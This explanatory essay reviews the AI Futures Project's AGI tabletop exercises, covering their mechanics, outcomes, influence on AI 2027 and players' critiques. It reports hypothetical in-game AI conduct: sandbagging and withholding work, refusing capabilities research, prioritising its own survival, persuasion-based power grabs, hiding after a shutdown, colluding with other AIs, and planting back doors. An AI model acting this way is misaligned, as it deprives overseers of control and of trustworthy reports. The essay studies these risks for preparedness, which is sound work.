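# The AI Futures Project's AGI tabletop exercises, 2024–2025: what happened in them and what they are worth

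## What the exercises are and how a game is played

A tabletop exercise (TTX) is a discussion-based simulation in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding crisis. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry describes a simple form in which members of an emergency team meet informally, usually with a facilitator, to discuss their roles and what each of them would do. Armed forces run similar exercises, which they call wargames, and people who write about AI tend to use the two terms interchangeably.

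The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, has built an exercise of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. The players act as governments, AI companies and the AI itself during a takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up AI research and moves quickly from human level to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task). The project has run over 30 games, according to its *About Us* page.

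Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, used to work on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, and called for more transparency from the top AI companies when he left. The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that tells the arrival of superhuman AI as a dated story with two endings. In one, the race between the United States and China continues, and in the other it slows down. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, who forecasts chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it readable. Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer, helped run the exercises. The project's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends rather than forecasts that the American and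 Chinese governments hold off superintelligence until 2040.

In *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (2023), Kokotajlo announced a role-playing game that he had long wanted to exist. Its players jointly act as a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and scheme against humans whom a game master controls. In the later tabletop exercise, most players instead take the roles of humans or human institutions, and the AI is one character among several.

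The project claims only that the games have helped its staff, and many of the participants, to think about how AGI might go. *AI 2027* gives a fuller argument, for scenario-writing in general. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that predicting superhuman AI is like predicting the course of a third world war, only further from anything in the historical record. They still think it is worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan, because working through the whole picture raises questions and connections that nobody had considered. Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov (2025), in the notes to *#39*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, go further and call tabletop wargames one of the best tools for preparing for AGI.

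A game can be good at preparing people for events but poor at forecasting them. RAND, a research organisation that has run hundreds of simulations, intends its *"Day After" AGI Games* mostly for preparation, so that policymakers and company leaders can practise decisions before they have to make them. The AI Futures Project wanted its games to serve both purposes, since it also used them to inform a published forecast.

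### The starting position

No full rulebook seems to be public. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a post about a similar game, told Kokotajlo that the rules were presumably ready to publish and asked to see them. Outsiders' knowledge of the mechanics comes from the project's short description, a few players' accounts, and a notice for a game in Montréal. People who want to run the exercise themselves can apply to the project through a form.

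According to the project's description, a game opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story. An American AGI company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China is close behind and has stolen the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so it now has a working copy. Research is speeding up on both sides.

The organisers start there because, they write, it is the last point in their story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They give three grounds for trusting the story that far:

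- Major government intervention is unlikely before some company has built an automated research engineer.
- No AGI company is likely to become secure enough in the near future to keep China out.
- The race appears to be tightening.

After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

So the game begins roughly where the authors stop being confident in their forecast. This makes sense, because trends in computing power or coding ability can support a forecast up to a point but give little help in predicting what a president would do on learning that a rival has stolen the most powerful software in the world. People arguing in character might at least suggest some possibilities. But the theft, the narrow American lead and the absence of earlier state control are all fixed before play begins, so a critic could object that the starting point shapes the result.

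### Roles, rounds and dice

The facilitator, who runs the game, hands out a set of characters. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an advertisement for a later version by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, has the clearest list. It offered the US government, a leading AI company (with its leadership and its safety team), China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Players' accounts show that the cast varies. In the game that AI researcher Steven Adler described in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025, the other roles included a US president, a chief of staff, and the whole AI safety ecosystem, played by one man. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #92: Behind the Curve* (2024) recounts a game in which one player played "NATO and US Allies" and joked throughout about how irrelevant those allies had made themselves.

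Some seats represent far more people than others. A player can make a fair attempt at imitating a president, who is one person with one set of motives, but the press and public share a single seat even though they are millions of people who disagree with each other.

Players are told to be realistic. According to the Montréal notice, each should do what the actor would really do, given its knowledge and incentives, so that the group produces the most plausible future it can. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, tried to do this when he played OpenAI, which in practice meant playing its chief executive, Sam Altman. He gave the alignment team (the staff who work on making the AI's goals match its developers') what it insisted on but pushed no harder than he thought Altman would have. At one point the company tried to raise its worries about alignment with the president, but the player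 in that role was busy with geopolitics and never responded.

To make a move, a player announces an action or approaches another player. Much of what happens next depends on whether the other person has the time and inclination to answer. The president ignored the warning, for example, though no rule required it.

The person playing the AI rolls dice near the beginning to determine its values because, as Adler explains, the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. In Adler's game, the roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. In Mowshowitz's game, it produced an AI with values close to what AI researchers call coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Mowshowitz considered a misaligned AI far more likely under those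 conditions, and credited the group's good ending to that roll alone. If he is right, the outcome of a game depends in large part on the odds assigned to the dice.

Dice can also settle struggles between humans. In Mowshowitz's game, after the American companies' projects merged into one, a roll decided who would control it. Altman lost, and Mowshowitz carried on as Elon Musk.

Play then proceeds in rounds. In Adler's game, each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. The Montréal notice describes turns of about 30 minutes, each representing one to three months. The AI grows more capable every round, including at training its successors. Adler's game took the basic pace of this progress from the *AI 2027* scenario. Players could decide how to respond to the takeoff, but that pace was part of the setting.

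The number of months each round covers determines how much time players have to act before superhuman AI arrives. In the *AI 2027* forecast, it arrives by the end of 2027, about nine months after the game opens. Players get nine half-hour rounds, or four and a half hours, if each round covers one month, but only three rounds, or an hour and a half, if each covers three months. In the three-round game, a president who spends one round on Taiwan uses a third of the available time.

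In the Montréal version, the facilitator has the title "Reality", plays every part of the world that no one else has taken, and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. If the company's player wants to hide a new model from the government while the government's player orders an inspection, for example, the facilitator has about a minute to decide which of them succeeds, or what the chances are. The facilitator makes many such rulings in an afternoon. In Adler's game, the facilitator came from the *AI 2027* team, so people from one organisation supplied both the forecast and the judgments about what followed from each move.

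The project says the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The Montréal group allowed three to four hours, and a player who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* remembered an AI Futures game that lasted six hours or more.

### Who has played, and how often

The project lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its past participants, along with congressional staffers and journalists. It gives no breakdown, so the share of players from each group is unknown. The list does not include heads of government or their close advisers, the people the games portray most often. Adler says the players at his table were to draw on experience in fields such as AI and national security.

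The earliest dated games took place in late November 2024, on the weekend before Thanksgiving, at The Curve, a conference meant to bring together people worried about AI and people who see it differently. Two groups played. Mowshowitz was in one of them, with the researcher Jan Kulveit playing the AIs. At the conference, Mowshowitz heard about an earlier game whose players had something like a national-security background, and he wanted more such people to take part. The project had therefore begun running games by autumn 2024 at the latest, but the date of the first one does not seem to be on record.

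The project has published three different counts of its exercises. *AI 2027* says that approximately 25 exercises informed it. The credits on the project's website mention "more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different people". The website also gives a total of over 30 games developed and run. These counts don't strictly contradict one another, because 25 is more than a dozen and the total may well include games run after the scenario was published in April 2025.

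The claim about hundreds of people offers a rough check on the number of games. Twenty-five games with 8 to 14 players each have between 200 and 350 seats, so "hundreds" is possible if few people played more than once. With eight players a game, the total reaches 200 different people only if nobody played twice. With eleven, there are 275 seats, and about a quarter of them could have gone to returning players. A literal dozen and one is too few, since 13 games have at most 182 seats. Approximately 25 is the more precise figure and also fits the number of people better.

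### Later versions

The game's dates and starting conditions differ between versions. At The Curve in 2024, the takeoff happened in 2026. The project's description gives an opening date of April 2027, and the version offered in Montréal begins in January 2028. The Montréal game starts with an AI that works like a remote employee, matching its company's best engineers at coding and human experts across a widening range of other tasks. This AI is perhaps weaker at programming than the original game's superhuman coder, but its abilities are broader. The Montréal notice also does not mention stolen weights. These differences make it harder to pool the experiences of people who played in 2024 with those of people who play the 2028 version.

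The change of date fits with what the forecasters have written about their uncertainty. In a November 2025 note, they said that when the scenario came out, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later.

In 2025 the project sought a full-stack developer, preferably one with experience in game design and a deep understanding of AGI risk, to build an online version of the game. It hoped that millions of people would eventually play through a takeoff. The main obstacle to playing on that scale was the need for a human facilitator, which language models could remove by playing the other characters. One reader of Mowshowitz's account had already thought it a missed opportunity that AIs were not playing the AI roles. The project expected the ideal online game to look and feel very different from the in-person one while conveying similar content.

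## What kept happening in the games, and how the project used it

The organisers' public summary of what happens in their games is one short paragraph on the AI Futures Project's website. They write that every game is different, and sort the outcomes by words such as "always" and "sometimes" rather than by number:

| How often | What happened |
|---|---|
| Always | Cyberattacks |
| In most games | The development of superintelligence by the end |
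| Sometimes | Governments "asleep at the wheel" that cede power to the leading company |
| Sometimes | An invasion of Taiwan |
| Sometimes | An AGI that follows human intentions, or a misaligned one |
| In a few games | A full third world war |

Across over 30 games, "sometimes" could mean four or fifteen. The organisers also don't say how often humans were still in control at the end, which is probably what most readers would want to know first.

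Some of these results depend heavily on the set-up. After an opening theft of model weights, continued hacking is unsurprising, and at the pace set by *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives unless the players do something drastic. Either dice or the person playing the AI determines its values. The passivity of governments, the invasions and the world wars depend much more on what the human players chose to do.

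### Wanting a deal and not trusting it

Race dynamics, the pressure to move faster and accept more risk because a rival might get there first, shape many of the games. In a 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that in probably a majority of games there is strong demand for some sort of deal, often from the leaders of the United States and China. They worry about misaligned AI and unemployment. Each side also fears that if it holds back, the other will let its AIs automate research and build weapons and robots, until it can win wars or perhaps even neutralise nuclear deterrence.

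Distrust makes an agreement difficult, because either country could sign one and then keep a secret data centre where AIs go on improving themselves.

Kokotajlo told this story to explain why he wants more research into hardware for verifying such agreements. Inspectors would first need to know where most of the chips are. If they could account for 95 per cent of the world's AI chips, a secret project could have at most 5 per cent. They would then need to know what the chips are doing, so that a treaty could ban training new AIs while allowing people to use existing ones. Kokotajlo thinks that locating chips and checking whether they are switched on is relatively easy, but that telling training from ordinary use needs more research, and doing so without exposing state secrets needs more still. Today, he said, the two countries would have to shut down each other's data centres and send people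 to check that the chips were cold.

"Probably a majority" is one organiser's recollection, and he uses it to support a policy he favours. People who accept an invitation to an AGI exercise may also worry more about misalignment than a real president would. Still, his account is more informative than the website's list because it includes what the players were trying to get.

### Two games with a government set on a pause

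Governments in the games ranged from inattentive to heavy-handed. The president in Mowshowitz's game ignored the company's warning, while the administration in another game, discussed below, took over the leading AI company. According to someone who played in two other games, the government in both was designed to be competent and very worried about AI. Those two games probably took place well after the release of *AI 2027*, since the player compares the first to Plan A, the policy the project published in 2026. If so, they could not have informed *AI 2027*.

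In the first game, the American government was competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was just as competent and worried, and it also considered American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players, including those for the AI companies, the safety community and Europe, behaved as they expected the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

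The player attributes the difference to what each country could do if talks failed. The United States has more computing power, so it can keep developing AI and expect to beat China, at some risk that the AI takes over. China has no comparable alternative, so it gains from almost any American offer of a pause that leaves it a share of the future. It had little hope of better terms in the first game, where even economic partners such as Brazil would not support its counterproposal for fear of opposing the United States. When China proposes a pause, it is asking the Americans to give up a race they think they are winning.

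Suppose, for illustration, that the whole value of the future is 100, that the United States wins any race unless AI takes over, and that a pause removes the danger of a takeover. If American leaders put that danger at 20 per cent, racing is worth 80 to them, and they should prefer a pause that leaves them with 85. China should accept the other 15, because it gets nothing from the race. But if the Americans ignore the danger, racing is worth the full 100 to them and China has nothing to offer. In "Optimal China", China's own aims made a deal harder still, because a split of 85 to 15 looks a lot like the American dominance it had set out to prevent.

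Even if China led on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it could still be in a difficult position. Kokotajlo and colleagues, writing for the project, forecast that China would have only about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, and he wanted to try the game again. China had little time to seek a deal, because play began only about nine months before superintelligence. The result might therefore reflect a hopeless position, a cautious player or a late start. The logic about fallback options is persuasive on its own, but one game of each kind adds little evidence for it.

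In "Optimal China", non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important. If the world has two years' worth of chip production installed and loses half of it, each month of new production goes from a twenty-fourth of the total to a twelfth. An attack meant to slow the race could therefore increase the incentive to seize Taiwan.

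### What the players did with the AIs

The organisers' list divides AIs into those that follow human intentions and those that are misaligned. Players tell stranger stories, several of them in the comments under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*. In that essay, Manheim argues that AI systems have reasons of their own not to help build more powerful ones, because an AI that does so is creating its replacement, and the company will discard the old model as soon as it has the new one.

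Someone who referred to "our tabletop exercises", and so was probably an organiser, described a game in which all the AIs were misaligned. They declined to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. This makes sense because a successor might not share an AI's goals, whatever they are, so the AI faces the same alignment problem as the people who built it.

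The comments also give good reasons not to rely on this. A misaligned AI might reason, as human developers do, that another company's AI will go ahead anyway. Companies also have an incentive to select AIs that believe their alignment methods work, since those AIs will do more research. Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on alignment being extremely hard. An AI only slightly smarter than humans might solve it, and then it would have no reason to hold back. Manheim concedes that companies could punish refusals or keep trying until they get a model that complies.

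In a second game, according to one player, the Trump administration took over the American company, and the AI then refused to help make more capable systems until the company put people the AI trusted in power. It was still willing to hinder China's progress. According to another comment, which seems to be about the same game, the AI was aligned with its "spec", the document in which a company sets out how its model should behave, but did not trust that the new leadership was. The commenter did not think the game was realistic, because the AI's starting values were an optimistic mix of loyalty to the spec and a short-sighted tendency to game its training tests.

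One commenter passed on a third story, in which the Western AGI was aligned but the other players did not know it. Whenever they tried to get more capability out of it, the person playing it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The others took it for a misaligned AI and were horrified. After the game, the AGI's player explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

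An AI withheld its work in all three games, though its values were bad in one and fairly good in the other two. A president who knows only that the AI has stopped helping therefore cannot tell whether its values are bad or fairly good.

The AI in "Optimal China" was less obstructive and did better. It wanted power but kept within some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because they mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would not have engaged in. Much of its influence came from persuasion. Past a certain level of AI capability, everyone who mattered strategically needed an AI adviser, and the AIs could turn any conflict among humans to their advantage. Humans under their influence might rewrite the spec to suit the AI's values.

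The player who reported this was unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games. Nobody at the table is superhumanly persuasive, so the other players or the facilitator presumably have to grant the AI that ability. A takeover by persuasion in a game then depends partly on how persuasive they let the AI be.

A reader of the same account objected that the game had too few AIs, because a company may run one model under thousands or millions of different instructions, and each version could then have its own goals. Someone who had been in the game replied that it did include many factions, but of very unequal size. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which all had essentially the same instructions, made up 20 per cent of the world's AIs at first and a bit more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled something like 90 per cent of the computing power,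 money and access to powerful people. A few players can reasonably represent such a world, provided computing power stays that concentrated.

### What *AI 2027* took from the games

In presenting *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues list wargames among its influences, along with extrapolated trends, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes, but they do not link any event in the story to a particular game.

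Their writing process resembled a game in some respects. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and continued until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that at each point they chose whatever seemed the most plausible continuation. But a few like-minded authors made every actor's moves, whereas in a game the person playing China can surprise the person playing the president.

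This process produced the race ending. The authors reached the slowdown ending by working backwards from an acceptable outcome, looking for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly produce it. In that ending, the American side gives up its lead of a few months to do safety research, and the research succeeds. So neither ending is a record of a game, although moves the authors had seen players make may well have influenced what they found plausible.

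In that interview, Kokotajlo mostly drew on sources other than the games to explain specific parts of the story. He based China's theft of the model weights on conversations with security experts inside and outside the AI companies, who told him that a determined Chinese effort would be very hard to stop. He estimated how fast superintelligence would build a robot economy by starting from the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and guessing that superintelligence could do such things about five times faster. Ten people playing presidents and chief executives are unlikely to settle such questions about security and industry.

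The games were more informative about how leaders would treat each other. Kokotajlo drew a specific lesson from them about deals and verification, but he used it to support a policy recommendation and did not credit it with any part of the *AI 2027* plot. The slowdown ending depends instead on a unilateral American pause. Kokotajlo does not recommend that path and says it depicts humanity getting quite lucky.

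### Testing a plan by writing it out

After *AI 2027*, the project moved from forecasting to recommending policies, and began to test policies by turning them into detailed stories. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If someone in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer should be able to explain why.

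One example is the proposal to make AI companies legally liable for harm. In the project's scenario, the leading American company in 2027 has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it stops. Liability may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma. The staff accept that liability could still be useful against other dangers or as part of a larger package. They criticize people who already expect a race and misaligned AI but propose liability anyway.

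A proposal that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing does not make a proposal good. The staff compare the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should demand one but would be foolish to award the contract just because it exists.

They also value the games because games tend to produce stories roughly in equilibrium, since each participant pursues the goals of one role. An author writing alone may forget that China would look for ways around a treaty, but the person playing China has a strong reason to remember. One reader doubted that equilibrium is a good standard, since ego and whim drive some leaders' decisions. The reader argued that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy without changing the country's interests. This objection applies more to the written method than to the games because a player can imitate a vain president,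 though a faithful imitation would also take the game out of equilibrium.

Writing out its own plan led the project to change it. The staff wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. They credit the writing for this change, which is a little surprising because distrust had been blocking deals in game after game. Perhaps they had learned from the games that a deal needs verification, and then noticed, when they wrote a plan with dates, that someone would have to start building the technology years in advance.

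The staff think the method's biggest danger is anchoring on one story. People tend to judge an event more likely once they have pictured it in detail, and authors spend months picturing one story. The games could help because they end in different ways, but less so when they all start from the authors' own scenario.

The resulting plan, *AI 2040*, centres on a verified agreement. As Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, the two governments ban rapid self-improvement by AI and require the data centres that train frontier models to publish what they do. Other companies and countries can then catch up. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since signing, for example because the new American data centres are in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones are in Canada. The first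 verification hardware would cost under $10 billion. The authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

The authors also wrote short scenarios for several alternatives. In three of them, talks fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance, much like the deadlock Kokotajlo had described in the games. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This also fits the two pause games, in which the leading country was the one that could get others to agree.

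One reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the plan neglected domestic politics. The reader wrote that it seems to assume American leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the government simply takes over the AI companies, despite strong political motives for doing so. The players had considered this possibility, and in one of their games a government takeover led the AI to stop work.

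## How players and other outsiders judged the exercises

Steven Adler came away from his game worried that powerful AIs might struggle with each other, or work together, while humans were not watching. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and left in January 2025 after four years there, wrote about the game that June in a newsletter post called *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He gave more detail in an interview with Fortune the same week (Goldman 2025, *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it’s time to start gaming out*). He is not a neutral judge, since he and Kokotajlo are friends who were on the same team at OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project thanks him for reviewing *AI 2027* before publication.

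### An afternoon as the AI

Twelve people played for five hours. According to Goldman, the roles included each branch of the US government, Taiwan, NATO and the Western AI companies trailing the leader. Adler played the AI, which soon became much smarter than he was. A roll of the dice had determined that it would put its own survival first. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence would make.

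The other characters kept asking Adler for advice about superintelligence, which led to some awkward conversations. His biggest surprise of the game came when a second player joined as another rogue AI, this one in the hands of the Chinese government. He told Goldman that the biggest power struggle might be among AIs rather than between humans and AI, because several AIs could connect with each other and compete to win. He now thinks that how directly AI systems can communicate matters a great deal, and he wants people to monitor the messages between them. AI agents with internet access and permission to work together might begin to collude.

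Adler proposes a remedy from cybersecurity, where professionals plan for "insider threats". A bank can't ensure that every employee is honest, so it limits the damage a dishonest one can do. Adler wants AI companies to treat their models the same way, with controls that let them supervise, restrict or shut down an AI even if it resists.

Adler already held part of this view. In early April 2025, probably before the game, he published a post arguing that companies should monitor their internal use of AI for signs of deception. So the game seems to have changed what he worried about more than what he wanted companies to do.

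Adler recommends the exercise because it helps people see which actions would make a difference if AI did develop this quickly. When Goldman raised the criticism that *AI 2027* was too aggressive and ignored limits imposed by hardware, energy and regulation, Adler called the forecast the state of the art and encouraged people to ask for a game at their own organisations. This doesn't really answer the critics, because a game that takes its pace from a forecast can't test that pace. But Adler's main argument was that the world should be ready in case the fast scenario happens, and someone who gave it only one chance in ten could still want to practise for it.

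### A shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, is another player's account of a game in Washington. The game was based on *AI 2027*, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and people who were or had been in government. Their AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss. The players shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but they still lost.

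The shutdown had taken a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The group did not play out what the AI did next. In a discussion at the end, they largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else by hacking, manipulating people or using some method they hadn't thought of. The defeat was therefore partly the players' own judgment, and a group that thought superintelligence was less capable might have called the same position a win.

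The writer's main lesson was that the players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to fight the rogue one. Leaving such AIs running is also dangerous, because humans might have to hand the whole war effort over to them and keep building stronger ones indefinitely. The writer does not resolve this dilemma.

Adler had worried about too many powerful AIs being in contact with each other, whereas the Washington players suffered from having none on their side. Both concerns can be valid, since people might want AIs to defend them and also want to read those AIs' messages. But each player learned about only half of the problem, which is a reason to play more than once, or at least to talk to people who have played in other games.

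### What the organisers report

The AI Futures Project (2025) told potential donors on the funding site Manifund that it had run about 30 games "to overall very positive reviews". It later put the number at about 35 and wrote that demand had spread solely by word of mouth from satisfied participants. Two people had told staff the exercise caused them to shift their career path.

No survey data seem to be public, so it is unclear how many players gave a review or what the less positive players said. The project was also seeking between $1.9 million and $4.7 million at the time, so it had a strong reason to mention its best results. Word of mouth is better evidence than polite feedback, because people don't usually recommend a four-hour meeting that bored them, but it tends to bring in people who resemble the earlier players.

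The two career changes could be enough to justify the time players spent on the games. Thirty-five four-hour games with 11 players each would take about 1,540 hours of players' time. Two people with 30 years of work left, at 2,000 hours a year, have 120,000 working hours between them. If the game caused both changes and made those two careers a little over 1 per cent more useful, that would make up for the players' time. Nobody has published enough about the two people to say whether it did.

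In May 2025 the project planned to run several games for senior officials in Washington, and if they went well it hoped to reach hundreds of people there that year. These officials' opinions would be especially valuable because officials are closer than most players to the decisions the game portrays. But no serving official, congressional staffer or journalist who played seems to have published an account, although the project lists staffers and journalists among its participants. Goldman's article is based on her interview with Adler.

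Confidentiality may explain some of this silence. At least one game took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. Staffers could still have written about what they learned, but many would probably rather not publish anything about playing a president who loses control of AI.

The published judgements therefore come mostly from people who were already concerned about AI risk. Adler had written after leaving OpenAI that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. Such players can say whether a game sharpened their thinking, but not whether it would help an official who arrives thinking the subject is overblown.

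### Six hours or an hour and a half

The most direct criticism comes from a player who had also tried The Endgame, a game designed by D. Scott Phoenix in which about 40 people play three rounds. The player thought they had "maybe" learned about as much in its hour and a half as in the six hours or more of the AI Futures game.

This is one person's hedged impression, and the order of the games could have affected it. The player seems to have played the AI Futures game first. That left less to learn from the Endgame, which makes its result more impressive, but the player also already knew the subject and the format and could get going sooner. A fair test would give each game to a different group of newcomers.

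The same player was frustrated by the facilitators in both games, because the player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies and the facilitators had time only for quick, improvised rulings. A player who thinks of a clever way to find a secret Chinese data centre therefore learns only what the facilitator believes about data centres, which may be wrong.

A game designer who had played The Endgame suggested giving each side a limited stock of computing power, talent, money and other resources, so that players would know without asking which moves they had the resources to make. But more rules take longer to teach, and Phoenix had kept the game simple so that people could learn it quickly. A designer who wants both a short game and reliable rulings will probably have to do much of the work in advance, for example by asking experts how the most likely moves would turn out.

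People can also learn some of this without playing. A reader of *AI 2027* asked why the misaligned AI in the slowdown ending does so little when the company is about to catch it. The reader suggested that it could have planted a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to restrain it. One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best so far. Players have half an hour a round and several people to negotiate with, so it isn't surprising that they missed these moves. Games are probably better for learning how people react to a move than for inventing one.

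Another objection is how much time and expert help the exercises require. Adler's game took 60 hours of its players' time, plus the time of whoever ran it. Austin Chen, who approved the AI Futures Project's appeal on behalf of Manifund, commented that the exercise was costly because it needed an expert facilitator in the room. Chen, who hadn't played, suggested a commercial board game and an online version, and Vollmer replied that the project might work on both.

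### Volunteers and their shorter games

Some people liked the idea enough to organise games themselves. A volunteer group in Munich advertised what it called the first such wargame in Europe, for up to 20 people, with roles including Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and The New York Times. Each turn represented a month and lasted about ten minutes, which left little time to negotiate a treaty. At that speed, the original game's nine months would take about an hour and a half, the same length as The Endgame.

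These games are weak evidence that players value the exercise, because an organiser advertises a game before its players can judge it. The notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance listed three attendees when the project recommends at least eight, though more may have signed up later. Better evidence comes from a group that played the original, rewrote it for a different purpose and then ran it again.

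### The game for animal advocates

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures, an organisation that wants the future to go well for all sentient beings, designed the game to find out whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid AI progress. Its staff first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn the mechanics. They then wrote a new scenario about animals, ran it at a summit, and revised it for Warsaw. The AI Futures Project gave early guidance.

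The new game had four rounds in three hours, and players generally worked in pairs. The organisers matched roles to people's expertise and added roles for meat producers, alternative-protein companies, advocates and funders to the usual governments and AI companies. The story opened in January 2029, with JD Vance as president and China introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

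The advocates did badly with their usual methods. They ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but consumers cared more about cheap and plentiful chicken. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and this held back alternative proteins in the United States for the rest of the game. Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, but once AGI could replace the employees, the government ordered the company to fire them.

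Some developments helped the animal welfare movement. Several other governments invested in alternative proteins to secure their food supply, and employees of AI companies who had become very rich gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. But as the United States and China moved towards war, governments put food prices and supply ahead of animal welfare. Some advocacy groups lost their tax-exempt status, and one frustrated donor tried to assassinate the American president.

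Sentient Futures concluded from the game that advocates should build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden large donations, form coalitions early and learn to talk about food security. The advice to act fast is harder to assess, because a four-round game gives a campaign little time to grow, however much time it would have in reality. The organisers also noted that an assassin killed the political activist Charlie Kirk the day after the game, which made its wilder events seem less implausible to them. The parallel is loose, since Kirk's death had nothing to do with a ruined animal-welfare donor.

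The organisers asked players for candid reflections and published paraphrases of some of them. One player said the game had made them sad. Another thought the animal groups had been woefully underprepared, and suggested that such games would be useful for testing strategies once the movement had some. A group of leaders discovered that they had no plan for a situation they considered possible. This may be the most useful result, because it doesn't depend on whether the scenario was realistic.

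The published materials include the scenario, role cards, slides and a feedback form, so other groups can run the game without asking permission. Sentient Futures warns that the results are not a prediction and depend on how well people imagined their characters. If it ran the game again, it would make players spend more of their moves on animals and fewer on the AI race. This would give advocates more practice at their own work but show them less of how easily a government preparing for war overlooks animals.

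## Whether the outcomes are evidence about the real world

Kokotajlo and colleagues cite their 25 or so exercises as part of what informed *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo argues for research on verification partly because players so often want a deal and can't trust it. Both uses assume that what people do in the games has some bearing on what would happen in the world. The AI Futures Project does not argue outright that if most games end in superintelligence and all of them include cyberattacks, both are likely in reality.

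An outcome's strength as evidence about the real world depends on how often it would occur in the games even if it were unlikely in reality. Suppose treaties would fail in nine games out of ten if real treaties tended to fail, and in three out of ten if real ones tended to succeed. Each game with a failed treaty would then triple the odds that real treaties tend to fail, and 25 such games in a row would multiply those odds by about 850 billion. That result is absurd because the calculation treats the games as independent. They share a starting point, a group of organisers and a type of player. If these shared features would make treaties fail in nine games out of ten whatever real governments are like, the 25 games are no evidence about real treaties.

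### The set-up, the facilitators, the players and the record

Every standard game starts with a race under way, stolen model weights and the beginning of a fast takeoff, so it can't show that any of these is likely. The organisers reasonably reply that the games are about what people would do given such a start. These starting conditions leave much of the outcome undecided. In the two games about a pause, changing which government was competent and worried reversed the result.

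But a finding of this kind matters only if something like the starting position comes about, and the forecasters have changed their views a lot on when that might happen. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028, a change made in about three months. His colleague Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, by which time a different American president would be in office. A game that begins in April 2027 includes a particular administration, and some of what players learn about "the government" may be about that administration's habits.

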